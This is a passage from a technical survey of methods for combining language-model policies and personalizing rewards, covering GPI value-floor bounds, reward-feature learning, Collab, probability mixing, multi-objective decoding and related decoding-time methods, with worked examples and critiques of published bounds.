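Another difference is that GPI always takes the highest-valued token, while chatbots usually sample from a distribution. If sampling has a 1% chance at each token of choosing one that ruins the response, only 37% of responses are still intact after 100 tokens. The sampling policy can therefore do much worse than a component that never makes this mistake.

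Always taking the top token avoids this, but it can move the policy very far from the reference model. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, its KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that response's probability under the reference model. For a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability one half, the divergence is 693. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 69, far more than any reward between 0 and 1. The value floor therefore applies only to the reward, not to the penalized objective that post-training usually maximizes.

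### How errors add up over a response

Suppose a response has T tokens and is rewarded only at the end, and every estimated value is within ε of the true one. Let M(s) be the highest average reward that any single component would earn by continuing from prefix s.

1. The recombined policy picks the token with the highest estimate. That estimate may be too high by ε, and the estimate for the truly best token may be too low by ε. The chosen token's true value is therefore at most 2ε below the highest one.
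2. The highest true value is at least M(s), because a component's average reward from s is an average over its possible next tokens, and an average can't exceed the largest value.
3. The chosen token leads to a new prefix s′, and its true value under the best component is M(s′). So M(s′) is at least M(s) − 2ε.
4. After T tokens the response is finished, and M is simply its reward. The reward is therefore at least M(prompt) − 2Tε on average.

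The penalty here is 2Tε, the counterpart of 2ε/(1 − γ) with T in place of 1/(1 − γ). With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is already useless at 50 tokens. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, every value would have to be accurate to within 0.00005.

Errors can accumulate this badly. Suppose a response has 50 words, each a single token, and its reward is 1 minus 0.02 for each misspelled word. The only component spells every word correctly. At each word, the true values of the correct and misspelled versions differ by 0.02, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions make them look equal. If the policy resolves every tie the wrong way, it misspells all 50 words and earns 0, while the component earns 1. Errors that always point in the harmful direction are unlikely to arise by chance, but a systematic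 bias could produce them.

Errors in the reward weaken the guarantee much less than errors in the values do. Suppose a reward model is within δ of the true reward for every complete response, and the component values are exact for that reward model. The value floor then holds exactly under the reward model. Switching to the true reward changes the component's score and the recombined policy's score by at most δ each, so the total loss is at most 2δ for a response of any length. With δ = 0.01, that is 0.02 instead of 20. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* similarly shows that, for policies that sample from the penalized optimum, errors don't grow with length if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward.

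Learned values generally don't have this consistency. In one of that paper's examples, a model writes a, b or c at random, and any response containing c is worthless. The correct policy writes a and b equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last token is a, the policy writes a 52.4% of the time. This is hardly noticeable over ten tokens, but over 1,000 it produces about 524 a's instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations. In another example, the estimates are correct but arrive one token late, and the policy gets no guidance from them.

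Accurate values also take a lot of computation to estimate. A developer typically samples many continuations and trains a network to predict their rewards. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, estimating one token's value by sampling alone takes 2,500 continuations for a standard error of 0.01, and 100 million for 0.00005. A network needs far fewer samples per prefix because it learns from many prefixes at once, but its worst error is then unknown.

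One remedy is to let the model delete tokens. The method in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* randomly adds or deletes tokens, guided by the estimated values, so a later estimate can correct an earlier choice. The paper proves that, for a broad class of estimation errors, the method's accuracy doesn't decline as the text gets longer. This guarantee covers sampling from the penalized optimum and does not restore the value floor.

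### Learning what each person values

Even perfect values are useful only if the weighted reward describes what a person wants. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a way to learn both the features and the weights from comparisons between responses. Barreto also led the 2016 work behind the classic theorems. The reward of response y to prompt x for person h is

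r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w_h. A language model computes the features, using a final layer that has been replaced with one output per feature. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the first response's reward minus the second's. For example, if two responses have features (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), a person with weights (2, 1) gives the first a reward of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the second a reward of 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5, and so prefers the first with a probability of 57%.

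Training fits the network and all the raters' weights together, and it requires comparisons labeled with an anonymous identifier for each rater. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using the person's rankings of a few pairs of responses. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which standard methods solve reliably. People don't have to explain their criteria or even know what they are.

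Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average prediction loss in the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population, including people who never gave feedback. For a fixed model, m raters and n comparisons per rater, the difference is at most

1/(3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))]

Here the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g is 3.69 if the bound is to hold with 95% probability. A measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and B how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the term with A. With A = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the bound is:

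| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.067 |
| 60 | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.027 |

Asking the same 60 people more and more questions barely helps, because they may not be typical of everyone else. The bound goes to zero only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater. A second theorem covers the model selected by training and adds a term for the size of the class of models it is selected from.

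The bound assumes the raters are a random sample of the people who will use the system. It also holds only on average over people, so predictions may still be poor for someone with unusual preferences.

### Whether a weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum can express many preferences because the features can be any function of the prompt and response. For example, a weight on length alone can't express a preference for answers of about 200 words, since a positive weight favors endless answers and a negative one favors empty ones. Adding squared length as a second feature makes this possible. Similarly, humor in casual conversations and humor in medical advice can be separate features with different weights.

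The important assumption in practice is that a fairly small set of features learned from some people also describes others. Giving each rater their own feature would fit any group of raters but might not help with a new person.

The main experiments can't test this premise, because the simulated users satisfied it by construction. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and its share of synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property and preferred the response with the higher total. The model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, didn't receive these properties and had to learn its own features from about 60,000 pairs of responses ranked by 60 simulated raters. The table gives its accuracy in predicting the choices of 500 new users, with 32 learned features:

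| Pairs ranked by the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A generic reward model that treats all raters alike scored 62.6%. Personalization therefore did better than the generic model with ten comparisons but worse with five. Fitting personal weights to the generic model's features gave only 62.9%, so distinguishing between raters while learning the features was important.

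A second set of experiments used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for users, eight on one data set and ten on another. The method learned from all but one of the reward models, then predicted the preferences of the one left out after seeing 50 of its rankings. It matched or clearly beat the generic model in most cases. This is better evidence for shared features, since nobody built these preferences from a known list. But each reward model reflects the average opinion of many people, and averages probably differ less than individuals do. The researchers also removed pairs on which the reward models largely agreed.

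### From predicted preferences to behavior

A good reward estimate doesn't guarantee a good policy. Barreto and colleagues leave finding a policy to other methods, including GPI, which can take the learned weights as input. Their bound covers average accuracy on pairs like those in the data, while the value floor requires accurate values for every prefix and token the recombined policy might consider. To test behavior, they generated 40 responses to each prompt with larger Gemma models and used the personalized reward to pick one. Simulated users preferred these responses to the ones picked using the generic reward model, and the preference was clearer when there were more responses to pick from. Ranking finished responses doesn't require token values, but it can't produce a response that none of the models generated.

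Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a bound on how far a personalized policy falls short of the best policy for a new user. They combine shared features with personal weights. Their algorithm finds all the rewards that fit the new user's comparisons reasonably well, then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across those rewards. The bound has two main parts. One shrinks as the original raters provide more data. The other shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from the new user, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

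This theorem requires that the raters' weights span all the features and that the comparison data cover the responses a good policy would give. It also requires optimizing a new policy for each user, which recombination is meant to avoid.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, apply successor features to tokens without training a new policy. They restate the distance bound for a policy that uses GPI over several optimal policies. Their version has no term for errors in the values, so it applies only if the values are exact. Their implemented method instead uses a single personalized reward model to score the most probable next tokens of one base model, then combines these scores with the base model's probabilities. It has no collection of component policies to compare, so neither classic theorem covers it.

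### Choosing each token with Collab

Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, come much closer to GPI. Their method combines existing language models to maximize a new target reward, and needs no further training. For each token, it works as follows:

1. Each component proposes ten candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate, the algorithm estimates the target reward if the component that proposed it writes the rest of the response.
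3. It subtracts α times the KL divergence between that component's next-token distribution and the reference model's.
4. It appends the candidate with the highest result, and all components continue from the new prefix.

Without the penalty in step 3, this rule is GPI restricted to the proposed tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues call the rule a "crude proxy" because a token's ideal value would account for the algorithm's ability to switch components again later. But the GPI proof also uses token values that assume one component continues to the end.

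When the algorithm considers only ten candidates per component, whether the value floor still holds depends on how they are chosen. If they are random samples from the component, the floor holds on average, given exact values and no penalty, because the best of ten samples is on average at least as good as the single sample the component would have written. If they are the component's ten most probable tokens, the floor can fail, because most of the component's reward may come from less probable tokens. In both cases, the algorithm can miss a much better token that no component proposes.

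The KL penalty can make Collab earn less than its best component would alone, even when the values are exact. Suppose component 1 always writes a token that has probability 0.6 under the reference model, and this leads to a reward of 1. Component 2 is identical to the reference model, and its best candidate token ends the response with a reward of 0.6. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.51 for component 1 and 0 for component 2. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, component 1's token scores 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 and component 2's scores 0.6. Collab therefore chooses component 2's token and earns 0.6, although component 1 alone would have earned 1.

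### The bound for Collab

Chakraborty and colleagues don't use the GPI theorem. They prove a separate bound on the shortfall from the best policy for the target reward:

shortfall ≤ min_j [δ_j + α KL(π_j ‖ π_ref)] + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref)

The first term, δ_j, is the largest difference, over all possible continuations, between the target reward and the reward used to train component j. The second is the penalty from step 3 of the algorithm. The last measures how far the best policy's distribution over whole continuations, ρ*, is from the reference model's, ρ_ref. It is the same for every component, so adding components can't reduce it. It can also be large. For example, if the best policy nearly always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million, this term is about 1.4 with β = 0.1, which makes the bound useless for rewards between 0 and 1, whatever the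 components are.

A developer usually can't calculate δ_j either. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the components' rewards as latent and unobservable, often because they are proprietary. The developer could use the closed form of the post-training solution to recover a component's reward up to a constant for each prompt, but only if training reached the optimum and the developer knows β and the reference model.

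The bound is also too small as stated. The proof adds one δ_j when it compares the best policy with component j and another when it compares component j with the algorithm, but the final formula keeps only one. A small example shows that the missing term matters. After a fixed opening, a response continues with either R, which earns a reward of 0.01, or L. After L comes either a, which earns 1, or b, which earns 0. The only component was trained on a reward of 0.5 for every response, so it is identical to the reference model. It writes L and R equally often, and after L it writes a with a probability of 0.005.

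Under this component, L is worth 0.005 and R is worth 0.01. Collab writes R and earns 0.01, while the best policy earns almost 1. The difference δ_j is 0.5, the component's penalty is zero, and with β = 0.01 the last term is 0.06. This makes the stated bound 0.56, but the actual shortfall is 0.99. Counting δ_j twice raises the bound to 1.06, which is correct but no longer informative.

Another step requires Collab's penalized value to be at least as high as every component's. The algorithm's definition does not guarantee this, although Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as if it did. Suppose two tokens both lead to a reward of 1, and the only component, again identical to the reference model, picks each half the time. Its penalty is zero, so its penalized value is 1. Collab always picks the same token, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69, so with α = 1 its penalized value is 0.31.

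Even a correct bound of this kind wouldn't establish the main claim, that Collab improves on its best component. If the bound limits the shortfall to 0.3, the recombined policy may still be 0.3 below the best possible reward while a component is only 0.1 below it. Guaranteeing an improvement requires comparing the recombined policy directly with its components. The value floor would ensure that the policy does no worse than its best component, but only for the version without a penalty and with accurate values.

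### Measured results

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Collab with seven combinations of data set and models, each with two component models, most of which had about 7 billion parameters. Four combinations used prompts from general dialogues and question answering, and three used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Collab had the highest average target reward in every reported comparison. The published rewards are rescaled so that Collab always scores 1, so they show the order of the methods but not the size of the differences.

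GPT-4 also rated responses to 300 prompts for qualities such as relevance and accuracy. Collab's response scored at least as high as the alternative on 50.00% to 73.75% of prompts. The alternatives were using each component alone, guided by the target reward, and picking the best of several complete responses from the components. These percentages include ties, so two equally good methods that sometimes tie would each score above 50%. If they tied on 20% of prompts, for example, each would score 60%. Collab scored below 60% in five of the 21 comparisons. Where it scored 50.00%, the alternative was strictly better on half of the prompts, so Collab can't have won more often than it lost. The ratings favor Collab overall, but less strongly than the percentages suggest.

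Switching between two similar models worked poorly. Using different models gave higher rewards, and adding more of them helped further. This fits the theory, since GPI gains most when different components are best at different prefixes. In one published example, both components calculate 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 as −10, but Collab correctly answers 0.

Good components and a good selection rule may not be enough to get close to the best possible policy. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes systems that choose one model to write each token. If at every prefix some component's next token loses at most Δ relative to the best choice, and the system always selects that component, the total shortfall over T tokens is at most TΔ. With T = 1,000, even Δ = 0.001 allows a shortfall of 1. If at some prefixes no component writes a good token, selection alone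 can't guarantee a result near the optimum.

Xiong and colleagues therefore train a small language model that selects a component for each token and corrects that component's output. The small model adds its own log-probabilities to those of the component, which amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities. In tests on mathematics, programming and following instructions, this method did better than earlier methods of selecting models for each token.

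## Multiplying the probabilities of several language models

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) requires token values, which post-trained language models usually lack. Probability mixing requires only output probabilities, which every language model computes. It raises each component model's probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. Under certain assumptions, this gives the optimal policy for the new weights, which is more than GPI can guarantee. But the proof applies to whole responses, while language models generate one token at a time.

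### Why the product is optimal for whole responses

Suppose component i is exactly optimal for its own reward R_i, and all the components were trained from the same reference model with the same penalty β. The closed form of the post-training solution then gives each component's probability for a whole response y to a prompt x:

π_i(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Raise each of these to the power w_i and multiply them. If the weights add up to 1, the reference model's probability appears exactly once, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

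π_1^{w_1} · π_2^{w_2} · … = π_ref · exp((w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + …)/β) / (Z_1^{w_1} · Z_2^{w_2} · …)

The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it and leaves the closed form for the weighted reward. The rescaled product is therefore the optimal policy for the new weights, and the developer doesn't need to know any of the rewards to construct it.

For example, suppose two models choose among three responses:

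| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.157 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.686 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.157 |

Neither model produces the second response most often, but the product does, because both models give it a reasonable probability. If a coin toss decided which model answers, the second response would appear only 35% of the time.

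The product can also be described without rewards, as the policy that minimizes the weighted average of its KL divergences from the components. This follows because each component's penalized objective is a constant minus β times the KL divergence from that component, so the objective for the weighted reward is a constant minus β times the weighted average of these divergences.

Since the product is optimal, its penalized score is at least as high as every component's, but its weighted reward without the penalty can be lower. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 0.25. The first reward is 1 for one response and 0 for the other, and the second reward is always 0. Component 1 produces the better response with probability 0.98, while the equal-weight product produces it with probability 0.88. The weighted reward is therefore 0.49 for component 1 and 0.44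 for the product. Halving the weight on the first reward makes departing from the reference model less worthwhile, so the policy with the best penalized score stays closer to it.

The components also need to share the same penalty β. If one had half the β of the others, its reward would count twice as much in the exponent as its weight indicates. They need the same reference model too, since otherwise the product stays close to a mixture of the references instead of any one of them.

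### What token-by-token mixing loses

Rescaling the product exactly requires a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible. Practical systems instead combine the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale them, add a token, and repeat. The resulting policy can be very different from the exactly rescaled product.

Suppose two models both start with a or b, each with probability 0.5, and are identical after b. After a, model 1 gives c probability 0.99 and d probability 0.01, and model 2 does the reverse. The equal-weight product is 0.5 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.05, for each of the responses "ac" and "ad", and it totals 0.5 for the responses that start with b. After rescaling, the optimal policy starts with a only 17% of the time. Token-level mixing starts with a 50% of the time, because both models do.

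Each model's probability for the token a assumes that the same model will choose the next token. When both models influence that choice, no continuation is likely under both. Teams of agents have a similar problem with their stored values when each agent recombines its policies separately.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, give a token-level form of the post-training solution that makes the error easier to see. For an optimal policy,

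β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the best penalized score available from prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the best available after adding token a. Both include β log π_ref as part of the reward. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V of the next prefix. Adding up the log-probabilities of a whole response cancels every V except the prompt's, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the total reward plus a constant. But a single token's log-probability still includes the value of what comes next, which is calculated as if the component will continue alone.

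Averaging these values overestimates what one policy can achieve for the weighted reward, in the same way that Nemecek and Parr's upper limit does.

The error can even break the value floor for the penalized score. Change the example so that model 1 starts with a 10% of the time and model 2 does so 90% of the time. Token-level mixing still starts with a half the time. The weighted average of the divergences from the two models is:

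| Policy | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Whole-response product | 1.02 |
| Model 1 alone | 1.10 |
| Token-level mixing | 1.32 |

A lower number means a higher penalized score, so token-level mixing does worse than model 1, even though both components are exactly optimal. Model 1 rarely generates the prefix after which the two models disagree, while the mixture generates it half the time. The loss also grows with the number of tokens on which the models disagree. In the original example, if they disagreed in the same way about each of 100 tokens after a, token-level mixing would fall short of the optimum by about 80β.

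One remedy is to score finished responses. Zhang and colleagues take a single model, with and without a description of the user's preferences in its prompt, and treat the two versions as components. They sample several responses and keep the one with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities. In the example, this ranking would correctly put "b" ahead of "ac" and "ad". However, it can only choose among the sampled responses.

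They also use the score to guide a search through unfinished responses. The value of the last prefix doesn't cancel in this search, so the ranking has the same optimistic error as token-level mixing until the responses are complete.

### Correcting for future disagreement

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) derives exactly what the step-by-step product omits. Its agents maximize reward plus α times the *entropy* of their choices, a measure of randomness. Zhang and colleagues show that the KL penalty for language models is equivalent to an entropy bonus if β log π_ref is added to the reward, so the same theory applies.

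Let Q_1 and Q_2 be the optimal action-values for two rewards, and let the new reward give them weights b and 1 − b. The optimal action-value for the new reward is then

Q_b(s, a) = b Q_1(s, a) + (1 − b) Q_2(s, a) − C(s, a)

where the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ_{a′} π_1(a′ | s′)^b · π_2(a′ | s′)^{1−b} · exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If the two policies are identical from there on, the sum is 1 and C is zero. The more they disagree, the smaller the sum and the larger the correction. If we look only one step ahead, C is proportional to the *Rényi divergence* between the policies, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The full correction also includes disagreement at later steps.

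To get the optimal policy, the agent multiplies each action's mixed probability by exp(−C/α), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. In the language example, with α = β and no discounting, C is 1.61β for a and 0 for b. The factor for a is therefore 0.199 and the factor for b is 1. After rescaling, the probability of a falls from 50% to the correct 17%.

Computing C exactly is feasible only in small worlds, so Hunt and colleagues trained a network to estimate it. Training repeats three steps:

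1. Take a recorded transition from one state to the next, and draw a random b between 0 and 1.
2. Use sampled actions to estimate the sum in the formula for the next state, with the network's current estimate of C inside it.
3. Move the estimate for the first state and action towards the result.

The network learns the estimate for all values of b from the same experience, without observing the new reward. But each pair of policies needs its own estimate, and the estimate becomes harder to learn when more than two policies are combined. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical in that case.

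They also tried learning C only for b = ½ and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This shortcut would be exact if both policies were bell curves with equal variance and C didn't depend on the action. In the language example, with b = 0.25, the optimal policy starts with "a" 26% of the time and the shortcut gives 23%.

### Where the correction mattered

The first experiments used an 8-by-8 grid with three pairs of tasks. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, GPI did well because committing to either task was nearly optimal, while the plain product failed to commit to a direction. When the tasks rewarded left and up, the product did well because a single path could satisfy both, but GPI didn't consistently take advantage of this.

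The third pair was harder for both methods. Each task gave a reward of 1 in a different part of one corner, and both gave 0.75 in a second corner. With equal weights, the second corner is worth 0.75 and each target in the first is worth only 0.5. The two trained policies agreed on going to the first corner and disagreed only once they got there, much like the language models that agree on a. The product and GPI both performed poorly. The corrected policy, which was optimal for all three pairs, went to the second corner.

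Hunt and colleagues then built the third task for four simulated bodies: a point moving on a plane, a five-jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". The corrected policy usually reached the shared target, while the plain product usually missed it. GPI failed with the point and the arm but almost always succeeded with the ant. The shortcut for C did nearly as well as the full correction except with the point, where adding GPI's values as a lower limit fixed most of the problem.

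The same paper extends the GPI theorem to the entropy objective. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(max_i Q_i(s, a)/α), rather than always taking the action with the highest component value. If the Q_i are exact values that include the entropy bonus, the policy scores at least as well as every component. For language models, a token-by-token rule can therefore guarantee a value floor for the penalized score, which ordinary GPI and token-level mixing don't provide. But the rule needs the component values under the new reward, which probability mixing was supposed to make unnecessary. The correction has a similar drawback, since a network would have to estimate C for every prefix and next token.

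### Multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the product formula into a practical method for language models, called *multi-objective decoding*. Each component model reads the prompt and the text so far, then assigns a log-probability to each candidate token. The method takes the weighted sum of each token's log-probabilities and appends the token with the highest sum. The components must use the same tokenizer, so that they divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture.

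Always taking the top token has its own justification. Shi and colleagues prove that, among all responses with at least a certain weighted reward, the complete response with the highest product is the most likely under the reference model. This holds because any response with at least as much reward and a higher reference probability would also have a higher product.

This theorem again applies to complete responses, and picking the top token at each step may not find the best one. Suppose both models in the earlier example start with *a* 51% of the time and with *b* 49% of the time, and *b* ends the response. The method picks *a* and produces a response whose product is about 0.05, although the response *b* has a product of 0.49. Tracking several partial responses at once, which the published algorithm allows, would avoid this particular mistake. Shi and colleagues expect little loss from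 working token by token, but they also list it as a limitation.

### Why the components need a penalty

The product formula depends on the penalty that keeps the components close to the reference model. Shi and colleagues show what goes wrong without one, using two rewards and four responses:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 0 |
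| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Without a penalty, component 1 always writes the first response and component 2 always writes the second. With equal weights, the fourth response is best. Swapping the rewards of the third and fourth responses makes the third best but leaves the components unchanged. A method that uses only the components cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot be optimal in both. A general version of the theorem shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large.

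With a KL penalty, the components' probabilities do differ between the third and fourth responses. If the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25 and β is 0.25, each component writes the fourth response 12% of the time and the third less than 2%. The equal-weight product writes the fourth 71% of the time.

The KL divergence works because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Every response the reference model can write therefore keeps some probability, which depends on its reward. Several other divergences share this property and have product-like formulas of their own, but the total variation and chi-squared divergences do not. If developers drop the KL penalty, as they did for *Olmo 3*, a component's remaining probabilities may reflect when training stopped more than how good each response is.

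### When the components are not quite optimal

No real component is exactly optimal, so Shi and colleagues also bound the cost of imperfect training. Let L be the largest error in any component's log-probability for a whole response, compared with the optimal policy for its reward. Let C now be a limit on the KL divergence between the reference model and each component, measured from the reference model's side. The penalized score of the product then falls short of the best possible one by at most

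2 · exp(C) · L

With L = 0.1, the bound is 0.54 for C = 1 and about 4,400 for C = 10. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because penalties and early stopping keep components near the reference model. However, the divergence can add up over the many tokens of a long response.

The exponential factor is unnecessary. If every component's log-probabilities are within L of their optimal values, their weighted sum is within L of the optimal weighted sum. Rescaling the product so that its probabilities sum to 1 adds at most another L, so its log-probabilities are within 2L of the optimal ones. The penalized shortfall equals β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, so it is at most 2βL. With L = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 for any value of C.

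The assumption that L is small is hard to satisfy. An error of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens. L also has to cover every response the model could write, including rare ones that hardly appeared in training. The bound applies to sampling from the product of the models' whole-response probabilities, so it doesn't include the loss from mixing the models token by token.

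### Results with ordinary weights

Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B to be helpful, harmless or humorous. With equal weights on all three objectives, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. It also generally outperformed parameter averaging on pairs of objectives. They also prove that parameter averaging can miss the optimum. Retraining a model for each weighting balanced harmlessness and humor better than multi-objective decoding, but required much more computation.

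They also combined three models with different strengths. One had 7 billion parameters and specialized in coding. The other two had 13 billion, one trained for safety and one on general feedback about response quality. The weights in the table are in that order:

| Model or weights | Coding | Arithmetic | Reasoning | Toxic outputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
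| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

All three mixtures reasoned better than any single model, and the last one was also the best at coding. But with equal weights, the coding score fell to 21.95, below that of the weakest component. Averaging the three models' coding scores would have predicted about 32, and nothing in their individual results suggested the drop.

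This doesn't contradict the product theorem, which is about the rewards the components were trained on, not benchmarks. The models also don't meet the theorem's premises, since they don't share a reference model and the coding model was trained to imitate examples. The theory covers that kind of training only by assuming that it implicitly optimizes some reward.

Shi and colleagues highlight improvements of 7.9% to 33.3% over the coding model alone for the last mixture on reasoning, arithmetic and coding. The 33.3% improvement is in arithmetic, where the mixture scored 44, lower than either of its other two components.

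### Planning for the worst weights

All these methods require someone to supply the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead look for a policy that does well under the least favorable weighting. Their method uses a single reference model rather than a product of several trained models. For each objective, a separate learned value function predicts the final reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response.

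Suppose two possible next passages have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4). With equal weights, the first is better because it scores 0.55 and the second scores 0.45. The worst-case weighting puts all the weight on harmlessness, which is the lower score for both passages, so the method favors the second.

At each step, finding the worst weights is a convex problem, so a simple search can reliably solve it. For those weights, the best penalized policy again has the closed form, with the weighted values in the exponent. Son and colleagues prove that the weights and the policy form an equilibrium, in which the policy is the best one for those weights and the weights are the worst ones for that policy.

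The guarantee covers one step at a time and requires correct values. The values are calculated as if the reference model will write the rest of the response, but the method intervenes again at the next step. The equilibrium therefore doesn't establish that the finished response is the best possible under the worst weights. The practical version also simplifies the calculation by sampling 16 passages of 16 tokens each, estimating the worst weights from them, and choosing the passage with the highest weighted value.

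Son and colleagues tested the robust method with Gemma 2 2B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each response on both qualities, and a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the reference model's response. The robust method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. The data set's 1,024 test prompts would give a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points on each figure, so this is weak evidence that the robust method is better.

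The robust method had a clearer advantage when scored by the reward models, earning the highest worst-case reward of all the methods tested. Multi-objective decoding had a lower worst-case reward than equal-weight decoding with value functions. In another test with up to ten objectives, the robust method stayed ahead of equal weights, but both declined as the number of objectives grew.

### Weights that adapt during a response

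*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's weights and adjusts them as the response develops. The components are copies of one model, each prompted with a different preference, such as "use concise language". The method requires no further training.

For each preference, MATO tracks how much more likely the text so far is with that preference in the prompt than without it. This running total, G_k, serves as an estimate of how well the response satisfies preference k. The new weights are proportional to

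(user's weight for k) · exp(−G_k/τ)

where τ controls how far the weights can move. If two preferences start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, then with τ = 1 their new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The next token therefore depends more on the neglected preference.

Luo and colleagues prove that this formula is the unique solution to a small optimization problem, which trades off attention to neglected preferences against staying close to the user's weights. The proof covers only the weights and guarantees nothing about the reward. The product formula doesn't provide that guarantee either. MATO multiplies the mixed probabilities by those of another copy that has all the preferences in its prompt, so the exponents add up to 2 instead of 1. It then runs 80 further updates that amplify the combined preferences.

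The main test had 945 questions, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 on every preference. With Qwen3-8B, 75% of MATO's responses scored at least 3 on all four, compared with 70% for only listing the preferences in the prompt and 74% for the best earlier method. MATO helped the worst-served preference more with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. That preference's average score was 2.25 with MATO, 2.00 with the simple prompt and 2.11 with the best earlier method.

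An ablation with Qwen3-0.6B separates the effects of the two additions:

| Version | All four preferences met | Worst preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no further updates | 21% | 1.62 |
| Adaptive weights only | 24% | 1.83 |
| Further updates only | 26% | 1.80 |
| Both | 27% | 1.87 |

Adaptive weights helped the neglected preference most when there were no further updates. When added to those updates, they raised its score by only 0.07. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for multi-objective decoding, whose components first needed about 131 hours of training.

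### Choosing among candidate passages

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the components to score text instead of multiplying their probabilities to generate it. A small model generates seven candidates for the next passage. Three *adapters*, small sets of added parameters trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score each candidate. An adapter's score is the average log-probability the model gives the candidate's tokens with the adapter, minus the average without it. The method rates candidates by comparing them in pairs, as in a chess tournament, and picks one at random, favoring those with higher ratings.

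A theorem in the paper shows that when a method adds up raw scores, a component's influence depends on its weight times the spread of its scores, so the weights alone can be misleading. In the experiments, the typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, honesty had about 9% of the influence instead of a third.

Probability mixing does not correct for differences in scale, so a component with a wider range of rewards, or a smaller β, moves the product more than its weight suggests. Swiss-Knife corrects for these differences by rescaling each adapter's scores to the same spread within every group of candidates. Without the rescaling, the judged honesty of the responses fell by 0.246 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed.

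Another theorem limits how much errors in the scores can change the choice. Suppose the method picks among N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(rating/T). If every score is wrong by at most δ, the selection probabilities change by at most

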